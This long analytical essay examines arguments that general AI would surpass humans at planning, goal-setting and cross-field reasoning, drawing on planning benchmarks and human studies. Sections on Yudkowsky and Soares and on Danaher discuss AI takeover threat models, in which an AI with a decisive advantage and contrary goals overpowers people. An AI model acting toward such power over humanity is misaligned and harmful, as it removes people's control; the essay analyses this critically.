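# Arguments that general AI would outperform humans at long-horizon planning, goal-setting and reasoning across fields

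## The claim and the argument for it

A general AI is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work people do, including work its developers didn't specifically build it to do. Many forecasters argue that such a system would outperform people by planning further ahead, pursuing goals more steadily, and applying knowledge from one field to another. Because it would be software, it would also work without sleep and share what it had learned by copying it. A person can accept some parts of this argument and reject others.

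### The basic terms

Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the strength of each connection until the network makes fewer mistakes. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the network learned. An instance is one running copy of the trained model, and a company can run many instances from the same weights at once.

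Each instance has a context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which serves as its working memory. Its weights normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns is lost when it finishes unless someone saves it or trains on it. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience gained after the main training.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and reacting to results. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires an agent to cope with uncertain outcomes and work with little or no human oversight. Developers usually make an agent by connecting a model to software that gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer.

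As an example of planning, goal-setting and transfer, suppose a furniture maker puts a manager in charge of opening a factory in another country.

Planning means choosing actions by predicting where they lead. The manager works out that the building permit will take a year, and orders the machinery so that it arrives after the roof is on. Whatever the manager uses to make such predictions is a world model, whether it sits in a spreadsheet or in the manager's head. The planning horizon is how far ahead the manager considers consequences. A manager who looks only as far as opening day buys the cheapest land, while one who looks ten years ahead may pay more to be near a port. (The similar term "time horizon" refers to a measurement of AI systems: the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs for it, that a model completes with a given rate of success, usually 50% or 80%.)

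Goal-setting matters because the owner may have asked only for better sales abroad. Somebody has to turn that into an aim specific enough to act on, such as a certain output by a certain date, and then into subgoals. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that a planner adopts to help reach a further one, such as getting an export licence or training a night shift. The manager also has to keep to the aim. If the local partner pulls out in the eighth month, the manager has to find another one rather than drift into renting out the land.

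Transfer means performing better in one field because of something learned in another. A manager who once scheduled operating theatres may schedule a production line better because of that experience. The project also requires knowledge of law, engineering, accounting and a foreign language. Hardly anyone is good at all of these, which is one reason companies send teams.

### Why planning, goals and breadth belong together

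One definition of intelligence links the three abilities. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They based this wording on what expert definitions have in common, and examined more than 70 of them, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026).

The formal version is simple in outline. An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment returns observations together with a reward, a number for how good the agent's present situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Since the environment determines what earns reward, the same set-up can represent a game, a puzzle or a factory. An agent's score is then

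Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and simpler ones count for more. Nobody can calculate this score exactly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind with Legg and Hutter among them, use it to picture intelligence as a continuum that runs on past the human level.

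Breadth enters the score through the sum over environments, goals through the reward, and planning through time. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and sticks to it. The other explores for 80 turns, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. At these rates the explorer catches up at turn 640 and leads from then on. Which agent did better depends on how much one values later reward relative to earlier reward, so anyone using the definition has to decide how far ahead to look.

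Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and reasoning, rather than listing them as ingredients, and observe that an agent lacking one of them would cope with fewer environments. This is a reason to consider planning, goal-setting and reasoning across fields together, but it does not show that a machine that gains one will gain the others. A machine could raise its average performance by improving at thousands of short tasks while getting no better at long ones.

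### Three statements of the argument

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, took over this definition and asked what would help a mind that runs on a computer to achieve its goals. He sorted the answers into four groups:

- Hardware: owners can give a digital mind more processing power and memory, while people cannot do much to upgrade their brains.
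- Self-improvement: a digital mind could rewrite its own algorithms, design new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and change its motivation so that boredom and fatigue no longer interrupt its work.
- Co-operation: it could copy itself, share skills, communicate with less misunderstanding, and work with its copies without conflicts of interest.
- Human handicaps: it could lack the biases that lead people to answer an easier question than the one in front of them, or to believe what is socially convenient.

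Sotala illustrates the importance of algorithms with a production planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Human researchers made those gains, so the example shows how much room for improvement an algorithm can leave, but not whether a machine could find such improvements in itself. Sotala notes that copying depends on there being enough hardware, and that nearly all the advantages outside hardware and copying depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. He calls the extent to which anyone could realise them an open question.

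Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts reproduces the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Five of the advantages concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a category that combines reliability, lifespan and sensors. The other five concern software: ease of editing, ease of duplication, shared goals among copies, memory sharing, and new modules and algorithms. Bostrom notes that human working memory holds only four or five chunks of information at once, and that brains tire after a few hours of work. He thought a machine with a larger working memory might directly grasp relationships that people can only work through step by step.

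Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a bolder case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, where steering covers planning, decision-making and overcoming obstacles. They argue in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* that good predictors converge because they are predicting the same reality, but equally skilled planners may pursue different goals, so better planning does not bring better aims. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* they hold that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and share experiences. They add that a strong lead on one or two dimensions might be enough for a decisive advantage, and offer the Spanish conquistadors as a parallel. The parallel is loose, because Cortés also had the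 help of tens of thousands of native allies and a smallpox epidemic. Sotala would count allies under "optimisation power", his term for an agent's whole ability to achieve its goals, which includes more than intelligence.

A review in the magazine *Reason*, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The accusation has some merit, because if "more intelligent" means "better at achieving goals", then a more intelligent machine achieves more by definition. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* Yudkowsky and Soares say openly that they use the label for capabilities, whatever inner process produces them. The definition is harmless as long as nobody treats it as evidence that machines will have those capabilities. That evidence has to come from showing how a machine would get them.

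These statements also support one another less than their agreement suggests. Sotala was a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, and he drew on earlier papers by both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Genewein and colleagues, from an AI company, give a similar list of six advantages, including fast input and output, large working memory and exact copying. They also list limits: some experiments run only in real time, moving matter takes time and energy, and incomplete knowledge restricts what any mind can predict.

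### The six premises

Put together, the argument for superior planning, goal-setting and reasoning across fields rests on six premises.

1. A machine can plan more deeply than a person: it can consider more options and follow their consequences further.
2. Deeper planning pays in the real world, so that whoever looks further ahead gets better results.
3. A machine can carry a long plan through to the end, recovering from errors and surprises on the way.
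4. A machine can set goals and hold to them.
5. A general AI's skill spans fields, and what it learns in one helps it in others.
6. Being software multiplies all of this, through unbroken work, higher speed and copying.

MIRI's *The Problem* claims that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour, because long tasks in a surprising world require both skill at foreseeing obstacles and a disposition to keep going when they appear. If this is right, an AI system could not become good at finishing long projects (premise 3) without also holding to goals (premise 4). *The Problem* adds that this requires no human-like desires, and gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that changes its tactics freely but never stops trying to win.

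*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a recent statement of premise 5. It argues that if innovation often comes from carrying ideas between distant fields, a system that holds most of recorded human thought could find connections that no person, organisation or discipline has time to notice.

The advantages in the two older lists bear on the premises very unevenly:

| Premise | In Sotala | In Bostrom |
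|---|---|---|
| 1. Deeper planning | More processing power and memory; fewer biases | Faster and more numerous elements; larger working memory |
| 2. Deeper planning pays | None | None |
| 3. Carrying plans through | No boredom or fatigue | Reliability and lifespan |
| 4. Setting and holding goals | Motivation open to redesign | Shared goals among copies |
| 5. Skill across fields | New mental modules; transfer of skills | New modules; memory sharing |
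| 6. Multiplication by software | Speed; copying | Speed; duplication; memory sharing |

Premise 2 has no entry because both lists describe minds, and whether foresight helps depends on the world. Its defenders mostly compare humans with other animals. Bostrom introduces his list with the gap between humans and other apes, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in thirty years no chimpanzee has won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. This is good evidence that the step from ape to human helped, but it doesn't show how much a further step would help.

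Premises 1, 3 and 4, and the part of premise 6 about copying, are claims about what a machine *can* do. A single working system would establish any of them, and the failure of a present-day system does not refute them. For example, Genewein and colleagues find that models in 2026 have clear weaknesses in robust planning, in tasks with very long contexts and in continual learning. This finding is compatible with their view that current methods might still lead well past human level.

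Premise 5 is mainly about what developers will build. A general AI has wide skills by definition, so the open questions are whether anyone will make one and whether its skills in one field will improve its work in others. Premise 6 also goes beyond possibility in its claim about multiplying. If an agent stalls halfway through every long project, copying it only produces more unfinished projects.

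The argument needs a further assumption about incentives to get from "can" to "will". MIRI argues that goal-directed behaviour is worth money and that the leading AI companies are openly trying to produce it. This makes it likely that companies will try, but none of the six premises implies how soon they will succeed or at what cost per task.

### Better than which humans?

"Exceeding human capability" can refer to at least three comparisons, and a machine could come out ahead in one and behind in another.

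The first comparison is between the machine and an individual. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. That is a low standard in the furniture maker's case, since the median person could not open a factory abroad. An experienced manager would be harder to outperform, so it matters whether a claim about "humans" means a typical person or an expert.

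General AI can also be compared with organisations. Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010. Without a limit of this kind, the experts could build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine could pass the test. Sotala reports an argument by Bach that corporations, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so general AI would strengthen organisations without changing their nature. Sotala replies that an organisation can add people but cannot make each of them think faster.

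The remaining comparison is with people who use AI. Their performance improves when AI does, so Genewein and colleagues describe human performance as a moving target. They consider a stricter standard, under which a system counts as superintelligent only if a large group of people working with it would do no better than the system alone. They decide against it, partly because people would still need to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

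Premises 1 to 5 mostly compare a machine with one person. Premise 6 extends the comparison to organisations, because copies of the machine can fill every post in a company. It does much less to show that the machine would outperform people who use AI, since a rival company can rent the same copies.

### What a decisive advantage would imply

The philosopher John Danaher discussed Sotala's paper in a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He used the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that future AI systems could have decisive advantages over people, and asked what else would follow if it were true.

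Some people conclude from the thesis that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent successor. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Danaher points out that this step assumes an advantage in all the abilities that machine design requires. None of the six premises above involves a machine that redesigns itself, so they could all be true without an explosion.

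The other conclusion is catastrophe. Danaher lays out the argument that an entity vastly more powerful than people, with goals contrary to theirs, would probably bring doom. Advanced AI is likely to be vastly more powerful than people, and it is likely to have contrary goals, so doom is likely. The Decisive Advantage Thesis supports only the claim about power. It gives no reason to expect hostile or careless goals, so that claim needs a separate argument. The claim about power is still necessary, because a machine with bad goals and only human abilities would be no more alarming than a person with bad goals.

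Danaher thought Sotala's advantages made a "reasonably powerful" case for the thesis, though he set aside the group relating to human biases and doubted that perfect co-operation among machines is as simple as it sounds. He found the links from the thesis to either conclusion "a little sketchy", because the advantages also have to be of the right kind. Self-improvement matters most for an intelligence explosion, while co-operation among machines matters most for a contest of power with humanity. For example, an AI system could plan and run factories better than any company, and so have a decisive advantage in that business, without being able to improve its own design or having any aim its owners would object to.

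## How planning ahead works

Premise 1 is that a machine can consider more options than a person and follow their consequences further. Computers have done this for decades in games and puzzles with exact rules. The advantage is harder to establish elsewhere, because the number of possible futures grows much faster than computing power, and predictions get worse the further ahead they go.

### The planning loop

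Planning is a loop. The furniture maker's manager, who has to open a factory abroad, goes through it roughly like this:

1. Represent the situation. The manager keeps track of the permit, the budget and the state of the building, and ignores the colour of the walls.
2. Generate options, such as three possible sites.
3. Predict where each option leads, using a world model.
4. Evaluate the predicted outcomes on a common scale, so that a cheap site with a slow permit can compete with a dear one near a port.
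5. Choose the option with the best outcome.
6. Act on it, or at least on its first step.
7. Revise the plan when events differ from the prediction.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for each predicted outcome, because each outcome opens up new options. According to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, chess players think of candidate moves, imagine the opponent's replies and their own answers, judge the resulting positions, and then pick a move. The possibilities form a tree that branches at every step.

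Researchers in automated planning describe problems in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that carries a package from Paris to London. One file lists the possible actions, what each requires and what each changes. Another gives the goal and where everything is at the start. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and a program can check that it does. The factory manager isn't given such files and has to work out what belongs in them, which is a large part of the job.

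### Why brute force buys little

If a planner has b options at each step and looks d steps ahead, it has to evaluate about b^d outcomes. In chess a player has about 35 legal moves on average. The table shows what it would take to examine every line of play, for a computer that evaluates a billion positions a second. (A half-move is one player's turn.)

| Half-moves ahead | Positions | Time needed |
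|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 0.0015 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 2 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 38 minutes |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 32 days |
| 12 | 3.4 quintillion | 107 years |

If each step offers b options, multiplying computing power by k lets a planner search log k / log b steps further ahead. In chess, where b is about 35, a thousandfold increase adds 1.94 steps, or about two half-moves. The gain is smaller in everyday problems, because a manager can choose among far more than 35 actions on any given morning. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* calls it "simply intractable" to evaluate every possible course of action in the real world.

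Processing speed, which Sotala and Bostrom list among a digital mind's advantages, therefore adds less to planning depth than one might expect. Sotala's production planning example supports this, since most of the improvement there came from better algorithms.

### What buys more

One remedy is pruning, or dropping branches without examining them in full. Suppose a chess program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then examines another move and finds a reply that wins the opponent a rook. It can stop examining that move, because the opponent's other replies cannot make it any better. If the program examines the best moves first, this method cuts the work from about b^d to about b^(d/2), so the same computer can look twice as far ahead with no loss of accuracy.

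Better evaluation helps even more. A planner that cannot search to the end of the game has to stop somewhere and estimate how good the position is. Conventional chess engines long did this with rules written by human experts, such as point values for the pieces. In 2018 DeepMind published AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of the game and learned, by playing against itself, how to evaluate positions and which moves were worth examining. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against about 60 million for Stockfish, then a conventional engine. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It played better while examining about a thousandth as many positions, though it ran on specialised chips and so used more than a thousandth of the computing power. Stockfish's developers added a neural network to its evaluation in 2020.

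Estimates of plan length don't always have to be learned. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) examined an old technique of planning as if no action ever undid anything. When a robot picks up a block, for example, the block also counts as still being where it was, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The difficulty of reaching the goals in this simplified world closely tracked the length of the shortest real plan, with an average rank correlation of 0.931 across three kinds of problem. A neural network that the researchers built for the same purpose reached 0.400.

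Subgoals are the other main way to reduce the search. A plan of 12 steps with 10 options at each step has 10^12 possible versions. If the planner knows two intermediate situations to pass through, it can plan three stretches of four steps separately, which takes only 3 × 10^4 evaluations. The quality of the plan then depends on choosing good intermediate situations. A manager who makes "buy the cheapest land" a subgoal may plan everything after that perfectly and still end up far from a port.

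Some problems have subgoals that always work. In Blocksworld, a classic test in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, the planner can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. The plan may be longer than necessary, but finding it takes almost no search. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a critique of puzzle tests for AI, notes that finding a near-optimal Blocksworld plan takes time proportional to the number of blocks, while finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

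In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that even deciding whether a plan exists, for general planning problems of the kind that PDDL describes, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-hard puzzles such as optimal Blocksworld, and probably harder. These results apply to machines and people alike, unless brains can efficiently compute things that computers cannot, for which there is no good evidence. But they concern the worst case, and one planner can still be far better than another on the problems that come up in practice. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess far better than an amateur, although neither can solve the game.

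### Planning with a faulty world model

In chess the world model is perfect, because the rules determine exactly what each move does, but a manager's predictions can be wrong at every step. If each step of a forecast has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a 100-step forecast has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. At 95% per step, the chance falls to 36% after 20 steps. In practice, one error may make later errors more likely, because the next prediction starts from a situation that doesn't exist.

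Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that using distant predictions can make a planner's decisions worse. They studied a planner that estimates its world model from limited data and then acts as if the model were correct. The planner multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. This gives a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 means looking about 100 steps ahead.

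Suppose that someone judges the results with a discount of γ₀, while the planner uses a smaller γ. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's loss compared with the best possible behaviour is at most

(γ₀ − γ)·R / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √( log(2·S·A·Π / δ) / 2n )

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, and n is how many times the planner has observed each action in each situation. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and Π is the number of policies that could be best under some world model.

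The term before the plus sign is the loss from short-sightedness, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The term after it is the loss from errors in the model, and it grows as the planner looks further ahead and shrinks as the planner gathers more data. An intermediate horizon is therefore usually best, and the best horizon lengthens as the data improve.

Planning further ahead increases the risk of overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is best whatever the world model predicts. With a long horizon, nearly any policy can look best under some model, so the planner can find one that exploits flukes in the data. For example, a manager who has seen two permits approved within a month may base a ten-year building programme on approvals being that fast, a mistake that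 would do less harm if the manager were planning only the next building.

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with 10 situations and 2 actions. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of experience and judged it with γ₀ = 0.99. Its loss was high for very short and very long horizons and lower in between. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, which corresponds to looking about three steps ahead instead of 100. This number should not be applied to real projects, because the effects of an action fade quickly in small random problems, so a far-sighted planner has little to gain. When the model is accurate, the loss from a short horizon also depends on the structure of the rewards and of the environment, and *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang,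 Singh and Tewari, sets out to describe this relationship.

Planning further ahead can also give worse results when the rules are known but the tree of possible futures is too big to search fully. Jiang and colleagues used a planner that samples possible futures to control a robot looking for valuable rocks. With 5,000 samples per decision, a moderate planning depth gave the best results. The best depth increased with 20,000 samples and again with 100,000.

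Planners that learn their world models with neural networks face the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon on four simulated control tasks and found the best results between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, planning took three to five times as long as at the system's usual setting of 6, yet performance fell by 9% to 86% on three of the four tasks. These planners observe the real environment again after every step, so a short horizon hurts them less than it would hurt someone who has to commit to a plan in advance.

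Better models let an agent plan further ahead. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) trained a world model to predict several steps at once instead of chaining one-step predictions. In a task where an agent has to get through a door into another room, with the goal 100 steps away, success rose from 36% to 68%. That comparison favours the new method, since it uses the best of three planners for each setting. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes another approach, planning further ahead in situations where the model has proved reliable.

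It's hard to tell which world model will be better for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on the same two-room task. The version with the worst one-step predictions was by far the best planner over long distances, and the two more accurate versions did worse than random actions. Choosing the version with the best one-step accuracy would have meant picking the worst planner of the three. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, so accuracy may not be the cause.

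### How far ahead people plan

Human working memory holds only four or five chunks, according to a passage by Bostrom that AI Impacts reproduces, which leaves little room for a branching tree of plans. Training lets people fit more into each chunk. According to the chess literature, experts remember typical groups of three or four pieces as single items, along with larger templates and the moves that usually go with them. Likewise, an experienced manager may think of "the permit process" as one item, while a beginner thinks of fifteen separate forms.

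*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) provides the most careful measurements of human planning depth. Participants played a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4 by 9 board. The rules are simple, but there are about 1.2 × 10^16 possible positions. Since planning can't be observed directly, the researchers built a computer model of a player and fitted it to each person's choices. The model searches a tree of moves, prunes unpromising branches, evaluates positions by counting patterns, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. In games between 40 people, it predicted 41% of the moves exactly. It also predicted how long people thought and where they looked.

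In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. They gained an average of 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, which is enough to score about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, while judgement of positions got slightly worse. Planning depth grew by roughly one move over the five sessions. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, depth and attention also increased, and judgement improved too.

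The model's estimate is that people plan four to six moves ahead, counting both players' turns, which is probably too high. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that only the first few moves form a concrete plan, that earlier research found lower numbers, and that their estimate falls if the model stops searching once further search wouldn't change its decision. The finding that people plan further ahead with practice is more reliable than the estimate of how many moves they plan.

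When another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned further ahead but played no better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the gain from planning further.

People do little search when they plan this way. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* estimates from the same data that players expand the search tree an average of 636 times per decision, reaching a depth of about five. It treats this as typical of expert play, in contrast to the quick and shallow simulation it attributes to people who are new to a game. The number comes from a fitted model and isn't a count of thoughts, but it is still far smaller than the 60 million positions Stockfish searches per second. People manage with a few hundred evaluations because they choose them well and because many problems don't need deep search. In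 the path puzzles of *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, players have to collect gems without crossing their own path. Going to the nearest gem each time solves some puzzles, but in others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to think up to eight gems ahead.

### Language models on planning problems

Conventional planning programs need someone to write the problem in the formal language PDDL. A general AI would have to work from ordinary descriptions, so researchers have tested language models, the neural networks trained to predict text that underlie today's most general AI systems. PlanBench, a widely used test from 2023, consists of planning problems whose answers a program can check. Early models failed most of its Blocksworld problems, even though these have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

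Newer "reasoning models" write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain point the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. On the Tower of Hanoi these problems began at about eight disks, or 255 moves.

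Critics replied that the tests did not measure planning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argues that the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but hardly any decisions, since a simple rule gives the next move. It reports that in preliminary tests, the same kinds of models wrote programs that print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, with very high accuracy. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that some of the puzzles in the Apple study had no solution.

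The objection about unsolvable puzzles is right, but it does not explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. The programs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the recursive solution is in many textbooks and a model could have memorised it. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models failed even when given an explicit algorithm. A model that fails when it has the method has trouble carrying out a long sequence of steps without error, which is the subject of premise 3.

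Given later results, the claim that language models cannot plan is out of date. Corrêa and colleagues tested models on 360 new problems in eight areas, including elevator control, deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They have since updated the study with models from 2026. Some Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks and needed plans of over 1,000 steps. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three conventional planners, two of them winners at the 2023 International Planning Competition, for up to 30 minutes per problem. They then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

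| Solver | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (conventional) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Random names help test whether a model is working problems out or recalling familiar ones. Debnath and colleagues found that when they replaced all the names in 40 Blocksworld problems, the success rate of an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only about 6%. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Sokoban and three other areas from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. In the four areas it never recognised, it still solved 134 of the 141 problems it had solved with the original names.

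Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all the conventional planners on problems about preparing sandwiches for children with allergies, which involve many repetitive actions. But it solved only 16 of 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while LAMA, a conventional planner, solved 34. It also used far more computing power and energy than the conventional planners, which ran on a single processor core.

Other recent tests had more mixed results. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% to 99% of the problems in four parts of PlanBench, while GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%. The low figures are hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results on the much larger problems of Corrêa and colleagues. The grading may explain part of the difference, because La Malfa and colleagues used another language model to grade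 the answers. When that model graded the same answers three times, the scores differed by up to 12 percentage points. Capable models can still fail at long plans. On Sokoban problems with corridors of 90 to 100 squares, GPT-5 solved 34% and Gemini 3 Flash 76%.

*PlanBench-XL* (2026) is closer to office work. Models have to reach a goal using a very large collection of software tools and find out along the way which ones they need. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%, and most other models scored below 60%.

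### Where this leaves premise 1

Machines can plan more deeply than people when the rules are exact and the facts are complete, and they could do so long before language models existed. The recent tests extend this to more general systems, although none of them includes human scores. But this advantage is over a person working with pencil and paper. People who use software already have most of it, because anyone with a laptop can run the planning program Scorpion Maidu.

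A general AI could do the work that people now do before the planner starts. La Malfa and colleagues had language models translate written descriptions into PDDL and pass them to a conventional planner, which raised GPT-5.4's results on PlanBench to between 90% and 100%. But those descriptions contained every relevant fact. In a project like the factory, most of the relevant facts are missing or uncertain, so the result of Jiang and colleagues applies to the machine as well, and it can benefit from planning further ahead only if its world model is better. A general AI may well have a better one, since it could draw on the records of thousands of construction projects, while a manager remembers a dozen. If it knows no more than the manager about how long the permit will take, searching a million times as many plans will not improve its estimate.

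## How far ahead better prediction helps

Premise 2 is that deeper planning leads to better results in the real world. A faulty world model can prevent this, as Jiang and colleagues showed, but a planner can try to improve its model. A harder problem is that some events may be unpredictable for everyone. If the furniture maker's exports in ten years depend on a trade dispute that nobody can foresee today, a brilliant manager will prepare for it no better than an average one.

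### The claim of diminishing returns

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that superior information processing helps less the further ahead one plans. They accept, for the sake of argument, that an AI system could far outperform people in many fields and pursue plans lasting years, but they doubt that it would be much better than people at choosing those plans.

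Their model is the weather. For the next few days, forecasters with powerful computers easily beat a rule of thumb. As they look further ahead, their forecasts drift towards the average for the season, which anyone can look up. Beyond some distance the best method does no better than the simplest, and extra skill buys nothing. Barak and Edelman think that economies, companies and countries behave similarly, because they consist of many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another. (They use "chaotic" loosely, for systems in which small differences at the start have large effects later.)

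Elaborate strategies depend on long chains of prediction. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. It can plan this way because the rules determine exactly which moves can follow. In business, surprises make most planned responses useless before the company gets to them. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, a role in which it would have little or no advantage over humans.

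### The Swedish test scores

As evidence they cite Swedish men's average scores on the army's cognitive tests, grouped by later occupation, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The army graded the men from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
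| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large companies score lower than doctors on cognitive tests but earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

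The scale's top grade of 9 is only two standard deviations above the mean, so the scale could not have shown an occupation averaging three, even if one did. The comparison with doctors does not have this problem, but it has others.

One is that medical schools choose students largely by academic results, which resemble cognitive tests, while companies don't choose chief executives that way. The job also takes ambition, contacts, a certain temperament and luck. Suppose companies picked the most suitable 0.1% of men, and suitability had a correlation of 0.25 with the test score. If both follow a normal distribution, the chosen men would average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the test, which is almost exactly the figure for chief executives of large companies. So the data are consistent with cognitive skill being one of several things that matter for leadership. This gives Barak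 and Edelman some support, since 0.25 is a modest correlation. But the correlation describes whom companies choose, and a cleverer executive might still have done better in the job.

Barak and Edelman reply in a footnote that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. But they also remark that success in the job is hard to judge, citing the disputed record of Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric. That weakens their argument, because a board that can't tell which executives succeeded is unlikely to learn which traits lead to success.

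The figures for the three groups of chief executives also support the opposite conclusion. Barak and Edelman count a job as long-horizon if its decisions extend far across time or affect many people. Running a larger company fits that description better than running a smaller one, and the chief executives of larger companies score higher.

The sorting of jobs by time horizon is open to dispute. A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that mathematicians follow research programmes for decades, while many companies worry about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

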